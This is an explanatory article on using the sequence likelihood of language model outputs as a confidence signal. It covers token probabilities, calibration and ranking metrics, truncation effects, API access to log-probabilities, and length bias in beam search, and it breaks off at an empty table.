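# Sequence likelihood as a confidence signal for language models: the chain rule, length bias and normalisation

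## Background: token probabilities and what a confidence signal is for

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It writes an answer in small pieces called tokens, each of which has a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, called its sequence probability or likelihood. Engineers and researchers use this number as a rough measure of how far to trust the answer, reasoning that an improbable answer is more likely to be a guess. But the number also depends on things unrelated to whether the answer is true, especially its length.

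### Tokens, logits and the softmax

Language models process text as tokens. A token is often a whole word with the space before it, and sometimes a fragment of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, commonly of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The splits can look arbitrary. In the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" in the middle of a sentence is one token, while "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two, "Any" and "how". A score built from token probabilities therefore includes one probability for the word in the first case and two in the second.

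Given the text so far, the model's neural network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words:

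| Next token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The third column adds up to about 7.5, and 3.32 divided by 7.5 is 0.44. This is the probability that "all" comes next in the text. The calculation doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so experiments have to establish any link between this probability and truth.

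### How a response comes about

To write more than one token, the program adds the selected token to the end of the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats. This process is called autoregressive generation. It stops when the program selects the end token, a special vocabulary entry that marks the end of a response. The end token has a logit and a probability like any other token, so the network also predicts how likely the response is to end at each step.

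Decoding is the step of selecting a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the example it always continues with "all", and the same prompt always gives the same text. Jurafsky and Martin note that such text tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why most systems sample instead. They draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" has a 44% chance of being chosen and "that" has an 8% chance.

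Systems that sample usually first divide every logit by a number called the temperature, which changes the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and that of the word "that" falls to 0.02; at 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95. Because the same word has a different probability at each temperature, comparing the likelihoods of two responses requires computing both at the same temperature.

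### What people use a confidence signal for

A confidence signal is a number assigned to a response, and it should be higher when the response is more likely to be correct. Many papers reverse the direction and call the number an uncertainty score.

One use of a confidence signal is to withhold doubtful answers, which the literature calls selective prediction. The system answers when the score clears a threshold and otherwise abstains. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions the system answers and selective risk as the average error among those answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. If it answers them all, coverage is 100% and risk is 30%. If it declines the 20 lowest-scoring questions, and 15 of those would have been wrong, coverage falls to 80% and risk to about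 19%. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate counts it as a right one, so a fair comparison of two systems uses equal coverage.

Instead of dropping a doubtful question, the system can pass it on. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, have a human operator in mind, in fields such as healthcare where errors are costly. Others pass it to a larger model, to save money on the easy questions, and here likelihood has a practical advantage, because the run that produced the answer has already produced its token probabilities. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*,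 worked out what the alternative costs when the signal requires $k$ sampled answers from the small model for every question. If the system escalates a fraction $r$ of questions, and one large-model answer costs $\gamma$ times a small-model answer, the arrangement costs $k + r\gamma$ per question, against $\gamma$ for calling the large model every time. It saves money only if

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}.$$

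With ten samples and 30% of questions escalated, the large model has to be more than 14.3 times as expensive as the small one. A likelihood score needs only one sample, and with $k = 1$ the same formula gives a threshold of 1.4.

Sequence likelihood takes little compute to obtain, but it may not be the right signal for deciding when to escalate to a bigger model. Low confidence in the small model is evidence that its answer is wrong, but only indirect evidence that a bigger model would do better. Pishehvar and colleagues observe that escalation helps on questions of medium difficulty, because the small model already gets the easy ones right and both models fail on the hardest ones.

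The remaining use is to choose among candidates. To classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", Jurafsky and Martin have the model continue the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of "positive" with that of "negative". The comparison is straightforward if each of those words is a single token, but not if one candidate has two tokens and another has nine.

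*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the alternatives to likelihood into three families: asking the model to judge its own answer, sampling several answers and measuring how well they agree, and reading the network's internal states, often with a small trained classifier called a probe. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls sequence probability the only confidence signal that exists by construction, although many commercial services return only the text, without the probabilities.

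The families of confidence signals do not all measure the same quantity. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pooled correlation of just 0.086 between models' stated confidence and the other signals it tested, which were internal probes and agreement between samples.

### Ranking and calibration

People want a confidence signal to have two properties, and it can have one without the other. The first is ranking, which means that correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. The second is calibration, which means that scores match how often answers are correct, so answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Here are four answers, two right and two wrong, with three invented scores for each.

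| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | yes | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Score A ranks the answers perfectly, so a threshold of 0.96 accepts both right answers and rejects both wrong ones. But it is badly calibrated, because it averages 0.96 when only half the answers are right. A person who saw 0.95 beside answer 3 would have every reason to believe it, even though it is wrong. Score C is perfectly calibrated, since half of the answers it scores at 0.5 are right, but it doesn't help separate the right answers from the wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions this degenerate case as a reason to report both ranking and calibration.

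Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the use. Ranking is enough for deciding when to withhold an answer, because an engineer can use test questions to find a good threshold whatever the score's scale. A score needs calibration if it is shown to a user or if a program compares it across models. For example, *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a routing method that compares a small model's calibrated confidence with a large one's.

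Researchers disagree about whether to put ranking or calibration first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking measures less useful for deployment because those measures don't test whether the numbers mean anything. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on ranking because its signals have no trustworthy scale, so a calibration measure would unfairly penalise them for that. Ranking is the better starting point for sequence likelihood, since the probability of a particular wording is not an estimate of the chance of being right. A score that ranks well but has bad numbers, like score A, can also be fixed by a rescaling that keeps the order, but no such rescaling can fix score C.

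### Three measures: AUROC, PRR and expected calibration error

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is how often you win. With score B, answer 1 beats answers 3 and 4, and answer 2 beats answer 4 but loses to answer 3. The correct answer wins three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Score A gets 1. Score C gets 0.5, the same as guessing, because a tie counts as half a win.

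AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the whole scale doesn't change it. Dividing each response's log-likelihood by its own length can raise or lower AUROC, because the divisor varies from response to response and can change the order.

AUROC also needs a verdict of right or wrong on every answer, from a rule or judge that Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, call the correctness function. For a translation or a summary, quality comes in degrees, and Vashurin and colleagues object that the cut-off between right and wrong has been quite arbitrary in past work. They use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. To compute it, discard the least confident responses step by step and record the average quality of what remains. That traces a curve. The PRR compares the area under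 it with the areas for random discarding and for an ideal score that always discards the worst response first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

In the earlier example of score B, a right answer has quality 1 and a wrong one has quality 0. The average quality is 0.5 with all four answers kept. It rises to 0.67 after answer 4 is discarded, falls back to 0.5 after answer 2 is discarded, and reaches 1 when only answer 1 is left. The mean of these four values, 0.67, can be used in place of the area. Discarding answers at random keeps quality at 0.5 on average, while the ideal order gives 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.79. The PRR is therefore (0.67 − 0.5) / (0.79 − 0.5), or about 0.57 using unrounded values.

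Two rankings with the same AUROC can have different PRRs. If four answers are listed from most to least confident, the orders "right, wrong, wrong, right" and "wrong, right, right, wrong" both have an AUROC of 0.5, but their PRRs are 0.29 and −0.29. AUROC weights all misplaced pairs equally, while PRR penalises confident errors most, because a wrong answer at the top remains through every round of discarding.

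Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the other property. It sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. With ten bins of equal width, all values of score A fall in the bin between 0.9 and 1. The average score there is 0.96 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.46. Score C has an ECE of 0.

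Score B shows how much ECE can depend on the choice of bins. With the same ten bins, each answer is in its own bin, the gaps are 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and the ECE is 0.375. With two bins the ECE is 0.225, and with one bin it is 0.025, which looks excellent. Using only four answers exaggerates the effect, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list sensitivity to binning among the main faults of ECE. Published studies also bin differently, which makes ECEs hard to compare across papers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each, and Hao and colleagues use fifteen.

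On real data too, two signals can be similarly calibrated but differ widely in how well they rank answers. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, ran Llama 3.2, a small open model with three billion parameters, on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. They scored its answers in several ways, including by its stated confidence and by sequence probability. The calibration errors were almost equal, at 0.124 for stated confidence and 0.122 for sequence probability. The AUROCs were 0.573 and 0.836, so sequence probability separated right answers from wrong ones well and stated confidence barely did.

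ECE also hides the direction of the error. Stated confidence was too high, averaging 98% against an accuracy of 87%, while the sequence-probability score was too low, averaging 78% against an accuracy of 89%. The two runs covered different numbers of questions, 638 and 310, but the gap in AUROC is too wide for this difference to matter much. The calibration figure for sequence probability deserves less weight, because Hobelsberger and colleagues first clipped the log-likelihoods and rescaled them to fill the range from 0 to 1. A different rescaling would have given a different ECE for the same model and answers.

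## Computing the probability of a whole response

The softmax gives probabilities for one token at a time. Getting from there to a whole response takes only the definition of conditional probability: the chance that two events both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the one. For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1).$$

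Each further token multiplies in one more factor, up to the last token $y_T$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The chain rule is exact and does not assume that tokens are independent, because each probability in the product is conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose a prompt asks who wrote *Emma*, and a model gives "Jane" a probability of 0.50 as the first token and "Austen" a probability of 0.97 as the next token after "Jane". The probability of "Jane Austen" is then 0.50 × 0.97 = 0.485. If no other first token can be followed by "Austen", the overall probability of "Austen" as the second token is also 0.485. Treating the tokens as independent would mean multiplying that overall probability by the probability of "Jane", which gives 0.50 × 0.485 ≈ 0.24, half the correct value.

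The chain rule assumes no independence between tokens, because each factor conditions on all the earlier ones, but the literature sometimes describes it inaccurately. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, use the same factorisation for translation and speech recognition and call it a "set of conditional independence assumptions". The nearest thing to such an assumption comes from the network. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that a transformer, the usual design for language models, reads only a limited number of preceding tokens, so in a very long text the earliest ones stop affecting the prediction. The chain rule still gives the exact probability under that network.

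### Scoring a response

Scoring an existing response takes a single run of the network, whereas generating one takes a run per token. The program joins the prompt and the response into one sequence and feeds it to the network, which outputs a set of logits at every position. Each set depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. The program converts the logits to log-probabilities, looks up the log-probability of the token that actually comes next at each position, and adds up the values for the response's tokens.

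For the answer "Jane Austen", with a probability of 0.80 for ending the response there, the calculation looks like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the prompt | Jane | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| the prompt, "Jane" | Austen | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| the prompt, "Jane Austen" | end token | 0.80 | −0.22 |

The log-likelihood is about −0.95, and $e^{-0.95}$ is 0.39, the same as 0.50 × 0.97 × 0.80. In *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) call sequence likelihood the most commonly used confidence score for generated text.

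The output at each position predicts the next token, so the prediction for "Jane" is at the last token of the prompt. A program that is off by one position compares every token with the wrong prediction but still returns a plausible-looking number. The sum excludes the prompt's tokens. Including them would give the probability of the question and answer together, so an oddly worded question would lower the score of a good answer. In a chat system, the prompt includes the hidden marker that opens the model's turn.

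Programs add logarithms because the product of the probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is $2^{-149}$, or about $10^{-45}$. A response of 150 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a likelihood of $2^{-150}$, which the computer rounds to zero. It also rounds every less likely response to zero, so it can no longer rank them. In the 64-bit format, the same thing happens at 1,075 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The sum of the logarithms for the 150-token response is −104, which is easy to store. Because the logarithm always rises with the probability, the order of the responses stays the same.

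### Why the end token belongs in the product

Leaving out the table's last row, the end token, gives 0.485 instead of 0.39. This is the probability that the response *begins* with "Jane Austen", so it includes the two-word answer, "Jane Austen, in 1815" and every other response with the same opening. Multiplying by the end token's probability of 0.80 gives the probability of the two-word answer alone. The remaining 0.097 is the total probability of the longer responses.

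With the end token included, the probabilities of all possible finished responses should add up to one. This holds only if generation is certain to end eventually. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) puts the point in general terms: the chain rule can factor any language model into next-token probabilities, but not every set of next-token probabilities combines into a language model. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give a small example with an alphabet of two letters. At the start and after each "a", the next symbol is another "a" with probability 0.7, a "b" with probability 0.2 and the end token with probability 0.1. After a "b", only more "b"s can follow. The finished strings are therefore the ones made up entirely of "a"s, including the empty string, and their probabilities add up to

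$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.7 + 0.7^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.7} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The other two thirds of the probability goes to strings that never end. Du and colleagues proved that this can't happen with a transformer, so the condition holds for current language models, at least when the program samples from the full set of probabilities.

Many responses stop without an end token. A program may cut them off at a maximum length, for example. The score of a truncated response is the probability that a response begins with those tokens, so it is slightly too high when compared with the scores of finished responses. Some experiments use a different stopping signal. Lin and colleagues wrote their prompts so that every response finished with a line break, which replaces the end token.

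### Three answers, A, B and C

Three invented answers, each to a different prompt, show how the product behaves. The token counts include the end token.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Log-likelihood | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 and 0.90 | −0.62 | 0.54 |
| B | twenty at 0.95 | −1.03 | 0.36 |
| C | nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.10 | −2.49 | 0.083 |

The token at 0.10 in answer C is the name that answers the question, and the other nineteen are the sentence around it.

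A has the highest sequence probability, although its first token, at 0.60, is less probable than any token in B. B ranks lower because its probability is the product of twenty factors below one, while A's has only two. C's last place is better justified, because the name, the one token that decides whether the answer is right, contributes −2.30 of its log-likelihood of −2.49.

### Temperature and truncation

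Besides sharpening or flattening the probabilities with a temperature, many sampling programs truncate them by removing the unlikely tokens. Top-$k$ sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The program then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, the retained mass, so that they add up to one again.

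A response thus has one probability under the network's own softmax and another under the sampler. With truncation, the sampler's probability equals the softmax probability divided by the product of the retained masses at each step. Anthropic, for example, fixes top-$p$ at 0.99 for Claude 4.7 and later models, according to its developer documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, so the retained mass is at least 0.99 at every step. The correction is then at most a factor of 1.22 over twenty tokens, but it can reach about 23,000 over a thousand.

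The truncated probability of a response is proportional to its full probability only if the retained masses multiply to the same number for every response, and in general they don't. Lin and colleagues rely on this proportionality when they argue that truncation leaves the order of responses intact. For example, a model might answer a question with "Yes" (0.50), "No" (0.40) or one of two other tokens (0.05 each). After "Yes", the end token has a probability of 0.50, a comma 0.45 and a full stop 0.05. After "No", the end token has a probability of 0.55 and nine other tokens have 0.05 each.

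| Probabilities used for scoring | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| full softmax, temperature 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| temperature 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| top-$k$ with $k = 2$ | 0.29 | 0.41 |

"Yes" is the more probable response under the full softmax, but "No" is more probable under either of the other settings. After "No", the alternatives to the end token are many improbable tokens, so sharpening or truncating removes most of their probability, while the comma after "Yes" survives both. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) credits Kempton and Burrell with isolating this correction. They found that its variation between sequences matters, not its average size.

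Greedy decoding picks each token with certainty, so every response it produces has a likelihood of 1 under the sampler's own probabilities, which makes the score useless as a confidence signal. The sensible convention is to compute the likelihood from the full softmax at temperature 1, however the program chose the tokens.

The decoding method also determines which response is scored. Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable one. For example, if the most probable first token has a probability of 0.50 and its best continuation also has a probability of 0.50, greedy decoding produces a response with a probability of 0.25. It misses any response that starts with a token at 0.40 and continues with one at 0.90, which has a probability of 0.36. With sampling, repeated runs of the same model on the same question can give different responses with different likelihoods, so one response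 may pass a confidence threshold while another fails it.

### One string, several token sequences

The network assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, and the same text can correspond to more than one sequence. GPT-4o could write the mid-sentence "anyhow" as one token or as "any" followed by "how". The probability of the text is the sum over every token sequence that spells it:

$$p(\text{text} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\text{spells the text}} p(y \mid x).$$

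The number of token sequences that spell the same text grows quickly with the text's length, so programs score only one, normally the one from the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. That sequence's probability is never higher than the probability of the text.

This matters most when a program saves a response as plain text and scores it later. If the model wrote "any" and "how" but the tokeniser reads the saved text back as one token, the program scores a sequence that the model never generated. Saving the original token IDs avoids the problem. A similar problem can occur where the prompt meets the response. Most vocabularies attach a space to the word after it, so if the prompt already ends in a space, the answer has to start with an unusual token that has no leading space. That token can have a much lower probability than the usual one, for reasons unrelated to the answer.

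### What hosted services return

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can read all of these numbers, but in 2026 the leading hosted services return few of them for their strongest models.

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells customers to drop requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they return no log-probabilities. For the previous generation, users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported that switching reasoning off gave them log-probabilities for the tokens that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 had written. Asking GPT-5.2 and 5.4 for two or more alternatives at each position often caused a server error. This error doesn't prevent users from computing sequence likelihood, which needs only the probability of each chosen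 token.

Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. This interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the reply empty. For Google's models, the evidence comes from users' complaints. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that neither model returns log-probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer programming interface lacks the older one's settings for requesting them.

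Engineers who want sequence likelihood are often limited to older hosted models, models with reasoning turned off, or models with downloadable weights. Scoring an answer that the model didn't write is even harder, because OpenAI returns log-probabilities only for the model's own output.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, called a trace, before the final answer. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, write the whole sequence as a prompt $x$, a trace $r$ and an answer $y$. The chain rule splits the probability of what the model wrote into two parts:

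$$p(r, y \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r).$$

If the score covers the reasoning trace as well as the answer, it mostly measures the trace. A trace of 2,000 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a log-likelihood of about −103. An answer token with probability 0.60 changes that by only −0.5. Two traces that reach the same answer can easily differ by more than 0.5.

Scoring only the answer, given the reasoning trace, has the opposite fault, because the score mostly measures whether the model copied its own conclusion. When a trace ends with "so the total is 42", the answer "42" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

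What one would like to know is how probable the answer is when all the ways of reasoning towards it count:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r).$$

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because the number of terms grows exponentially with length. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) make this point about sums over sequences in general. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences of ten tokens, and traces are far longer than that.

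Sampling a few traces and averaging the answer's probability over them gives an estimate of the sum. Suppose that the answer "42" has a probability of 0.98 after three of five traces, which reach a total of 42, and 0.01 after the other two, which reach 56. The average is 0.59, whereas using only one of the traces that reach 42 would have given 0.98. The estimate needs several long generations, so it loses likelihood's computational advantage. It also needs access to the traces. Anthropic's native interface can return a summary of the model's thinking, but the summary can't replace $r$ in the formula because it isn't the text that the answer followed from.

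### The probability of a string and the truth of a claim

Even when computed correctly, a sequence probability measures only how likely the model is to produce exactly this string after this prompt. Lin and colleagues describe it as the predicted probability that "s follows x, according to the training data", where s is the response. Aboulalaâ makes the same point about training text, where a high probability means that a passage is typical, not that it is correct.

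Details irrelevant to the question therefore affect the score. As an example, Lin and colleagues ask what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. A response may repeat the date and mention Buzz Aldrin before it gets to the Moon landing. These additions hardly affect whether the response answers the question, but each of their tokens contributes a factor to the product.

Another consequence is that different wordings of the same answer split its probability. Suppose the model, asked who wrote *Emma*, gives 0.39 to "Jane Austen" and 0.41 to "The author is Jane Austen". Both responses are right and their probabilities add up to 0.80, but whichever one the program generates scores only about 0.4. Suppose the model also gives 0.60 to "1816" when asked for the year of Austen's death, which was 1817. A threshold of 0.5 would then accept the wrong year and reject the right author, because the model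 has two usual ways of naming the author but only one of giving a year.

Semantic entropy, one of the established alternatives Aichberger and colleagues describe, deals with this by grouping sampled responses that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the probability spreads across the groups. Both sentences about Austen would fall into one group, so the choice between them would no longer count as uncertainty.

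The total of 0.80 is the probability that the model names Jane Austen in one of those two wordings, not the probability that the claim is true. If the training data had repeated a false attribution often enough, the same calculation could give 0.80 to the wrong author. Aichberger and colleagues note that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer when the training data are consistent but inaccurate.

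## Why raw probability favours short responses

A short answer can have a higher sequence probability than a long one even if the long one's tokens are more probable, as answers A and B showed. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, so every token added to a text lowers its probability. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, gives this as the reason why translation programs lean towards short sentences. The effect is large even when every token is nearly certain. Here each token has a probability of 0.95:

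| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| 50 | −2.56 | 0.077 |
| 200 | −10.26 | 0.000035 |

The model assigns the same probability to every token in all three rows, yet the 10-token response is about 17,000 times as probable as the 200-token one. The 10-token response would need tokens with a probability of about 0.36 each to score as low as the 200-token response.

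### Length times entropy

In real responses the token probabilities vary, and the general rule uses entropy. The entropy of a next-token distribution is the average of $-\ln p$ over all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain and large when many tokens are about equally likely. For the four continuations of "So long and thanks for", it is 1.21. Sampling one of those four words therefore lowers the log-likelihood by 1.21 on average. The drop is 0.81 if the word is "all" and 2.51 if it is "that".

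Over a whole response of $L$ tokens, these contributions add up to roughly

$$\log p(y \mid x) \approx -L\,\bar{H},$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy over the $L$ steps. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a precise version. As a sampled text gets longer, the gap between its NLL per token and the average entropy shrinks towards zero. They don't assume that tokens are independent or that the entropy stays the same through the text, only that token probabilities don't get arbitrarily close to zero. Luck in the sampling still moves the total up or down, but these departures typically grow with the square root of the length, while $L\bar{H}$ grows with the length itself.

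The theorem applies to text sampled from the full softmax. The most probable token's log-probability is never below $-H$, so greedy responses lose less log-probability per token than sampled ones, but their log-likelihood still falls with every token.

A response's NLL is its length multiplied by its average NLL per token, so whichever of the two varies more has more influence on the ranking. Suppose the responses in a test have between 10 and 200 tokens, and their average NLL per token lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The least certain 10-token response has a log-likelihood of −3 and the most certain 200-token response has −20, so every 10-token response ranks above every 200-token response. If all responses had five or six tokens, the ranking would mostly reflect the model's certainty per token.

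### Three claims about length

The statement that likelihood favours short responses can mean three different things:

1. Longer strings have lower probabilities.
2. The single most probable response can be much shorter than almost everything the model generates.
3. A longer response deserves less confidence, because its probability is lower.

When one string is the beginning of another, the longer string always has the lower probability. A longer finished response can be more probable than a shorter one. In the earlier example, "The author is Jane Austen" had a probability of 0.41 and "Jane Austen" had 0.39. But longer responses tend to have lower probabilities because there are many more possible sequences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ times as many sequences of twenty tokens as of ten, and the finished responses of each length share a total probability of at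 most 1.

The most probable response, called the mode, can be shorter than a typical response. Suppose a model answers a request with "No comment" 5% of the time and writes a full reply the other 95%. At several points in the full reply, the model chooses among three equally probable wordings.

| Points with three wordings | Number of full replies | Probability of each | Probability of "No comment" |
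|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.035 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.0039 | 0.05 |

In every row, 95% of sampled responses are full replies. But from three points onwards the most probable single response is "No comment", and with five points it is about 13 times as probable as any single full reply. This happens because the 95% is split among more wordings as the number of points grows, while the probability of a refusal stays the same.

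Aboulalaâ makes the same point about modes with a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about a trillion times as probable as any particular sequence with 80 heads and 20 tails. Yet this sequence almost never occurs, because its probability is only about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. The $5 \times 10^{20}$ sequences with exactly 80 heads have a combined probability of about 10%. Information theorists call such sequences typical. A sampled response is likewise almost always typical and almost never the mode, unless it is very short or the model is very sure of every token.

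It is a mistake to treat a longer response's lower probability as lower confidence in its content, unless longer answers are wrong more often. In the table above, a full reply's probability falls from 0.32 to 0.0039 as the number of alternative wordings grows, even though all 243 replies could make the same correct statement.

Longer answers should sometimes get lower scores, because a response with ten claims has more chances to contain a mistake than a response with one. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten are right 60% of the time, so a correctness function that fails any response with an error will fail long responses more often. Even then, likelihood falls much too fast, because it falls with every token instead of every claim. If the ten claims take up 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, the sequence probability is 0.000035.

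### Short translations and wide beams

Machine translation researchers knew about the preference for short outputs long before large language models existed. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, quote a 1990 paper in which Brown and colleagues complained that their scores "improperly favored" short English strings. The statistical translation systems of that period had explicit components for predicting translation length, but their designers still had to add a bonus for each word. Neural translation systems, which generate a translation token by token as language models do, seemed likely to learn the right length from the training data.

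Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, describe a neural model that suggested chat replies. The model was trained on billions of examples, but its suggestions were still systematically too short. They attribute this to training, which adjusts one token's probability at a time. A wrong one-token reply and a correct twenty-token reply compete directly for probability only at the first token. Once the correct first token is clearly more probable, widening the gap barely reduces the training loss, but the other nineteen tokens all reduce the probability of the correct reply.

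Sountsov and Sarawagi tested the explanation on artificial data. The best correct sequence had a true probability of 0.54, whatever its length, and the wrong one-token sequence had 0.40. They trained the model with a penalty on large parameters, a common precaution against fitting noise. At one moderate setting of the penalty, the model could not separate the correct sequence from the wrong one once the correct one had more than two tokens.

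Their chat model also sometimes became less accurate when the program searched harder for probable replies. The usual search method is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, called the beam size, while greedy decoding keeps only one. At each step, the program extends all of them by one token and keeps only the most probable results. A larger beam size finds more probable outputs, so one would expect better translations.

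Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that translation quality rose with beam size up to a point and then fell in almost all of the eight language pairs they tested. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. The decline was mainly due to shorter translations. In a German example from the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), greedy decoding produces a sentence that describes a woman's husband as a former Tory councillor, while a wide beam finds a more probable sentence that leaves out the party.

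### The score of stopping at once

In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) use the end token to connect short translations with wide beams. A translation model can always choose the end token first and produce an empty translation, so the most probable translation must have a log-probability at least as high as the empty one's.

In Murray and Chiang's example, the correct translation is "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", and the empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1, or a probability of about 1 in 24,000. Sampling from the model would therefore almost never produce the empty translation. But a translation whose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3 totals −10.2 at 34 tokens, so from that length on it scores below the empty one. Murray and Chiang describe this limit as a budget. At the first step, the model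 has to make the end token improbable enough to leave room for the total log-likelihood of a translation it has not yet generated.

The size of the beam decides whether the empty translation gets a chance to win. In the example it ranks 622nd at the first step. A beam of 10 discards it immediately, and a discarded candidate can't come back. A beam of 1,000 keeps it. Its score then stays at −10.1, while the scores of the unfinished translations fall with every token. Murray and Chiang measured the result on a Russian–English system, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation:

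| Beam size | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation |
|---|---|---|
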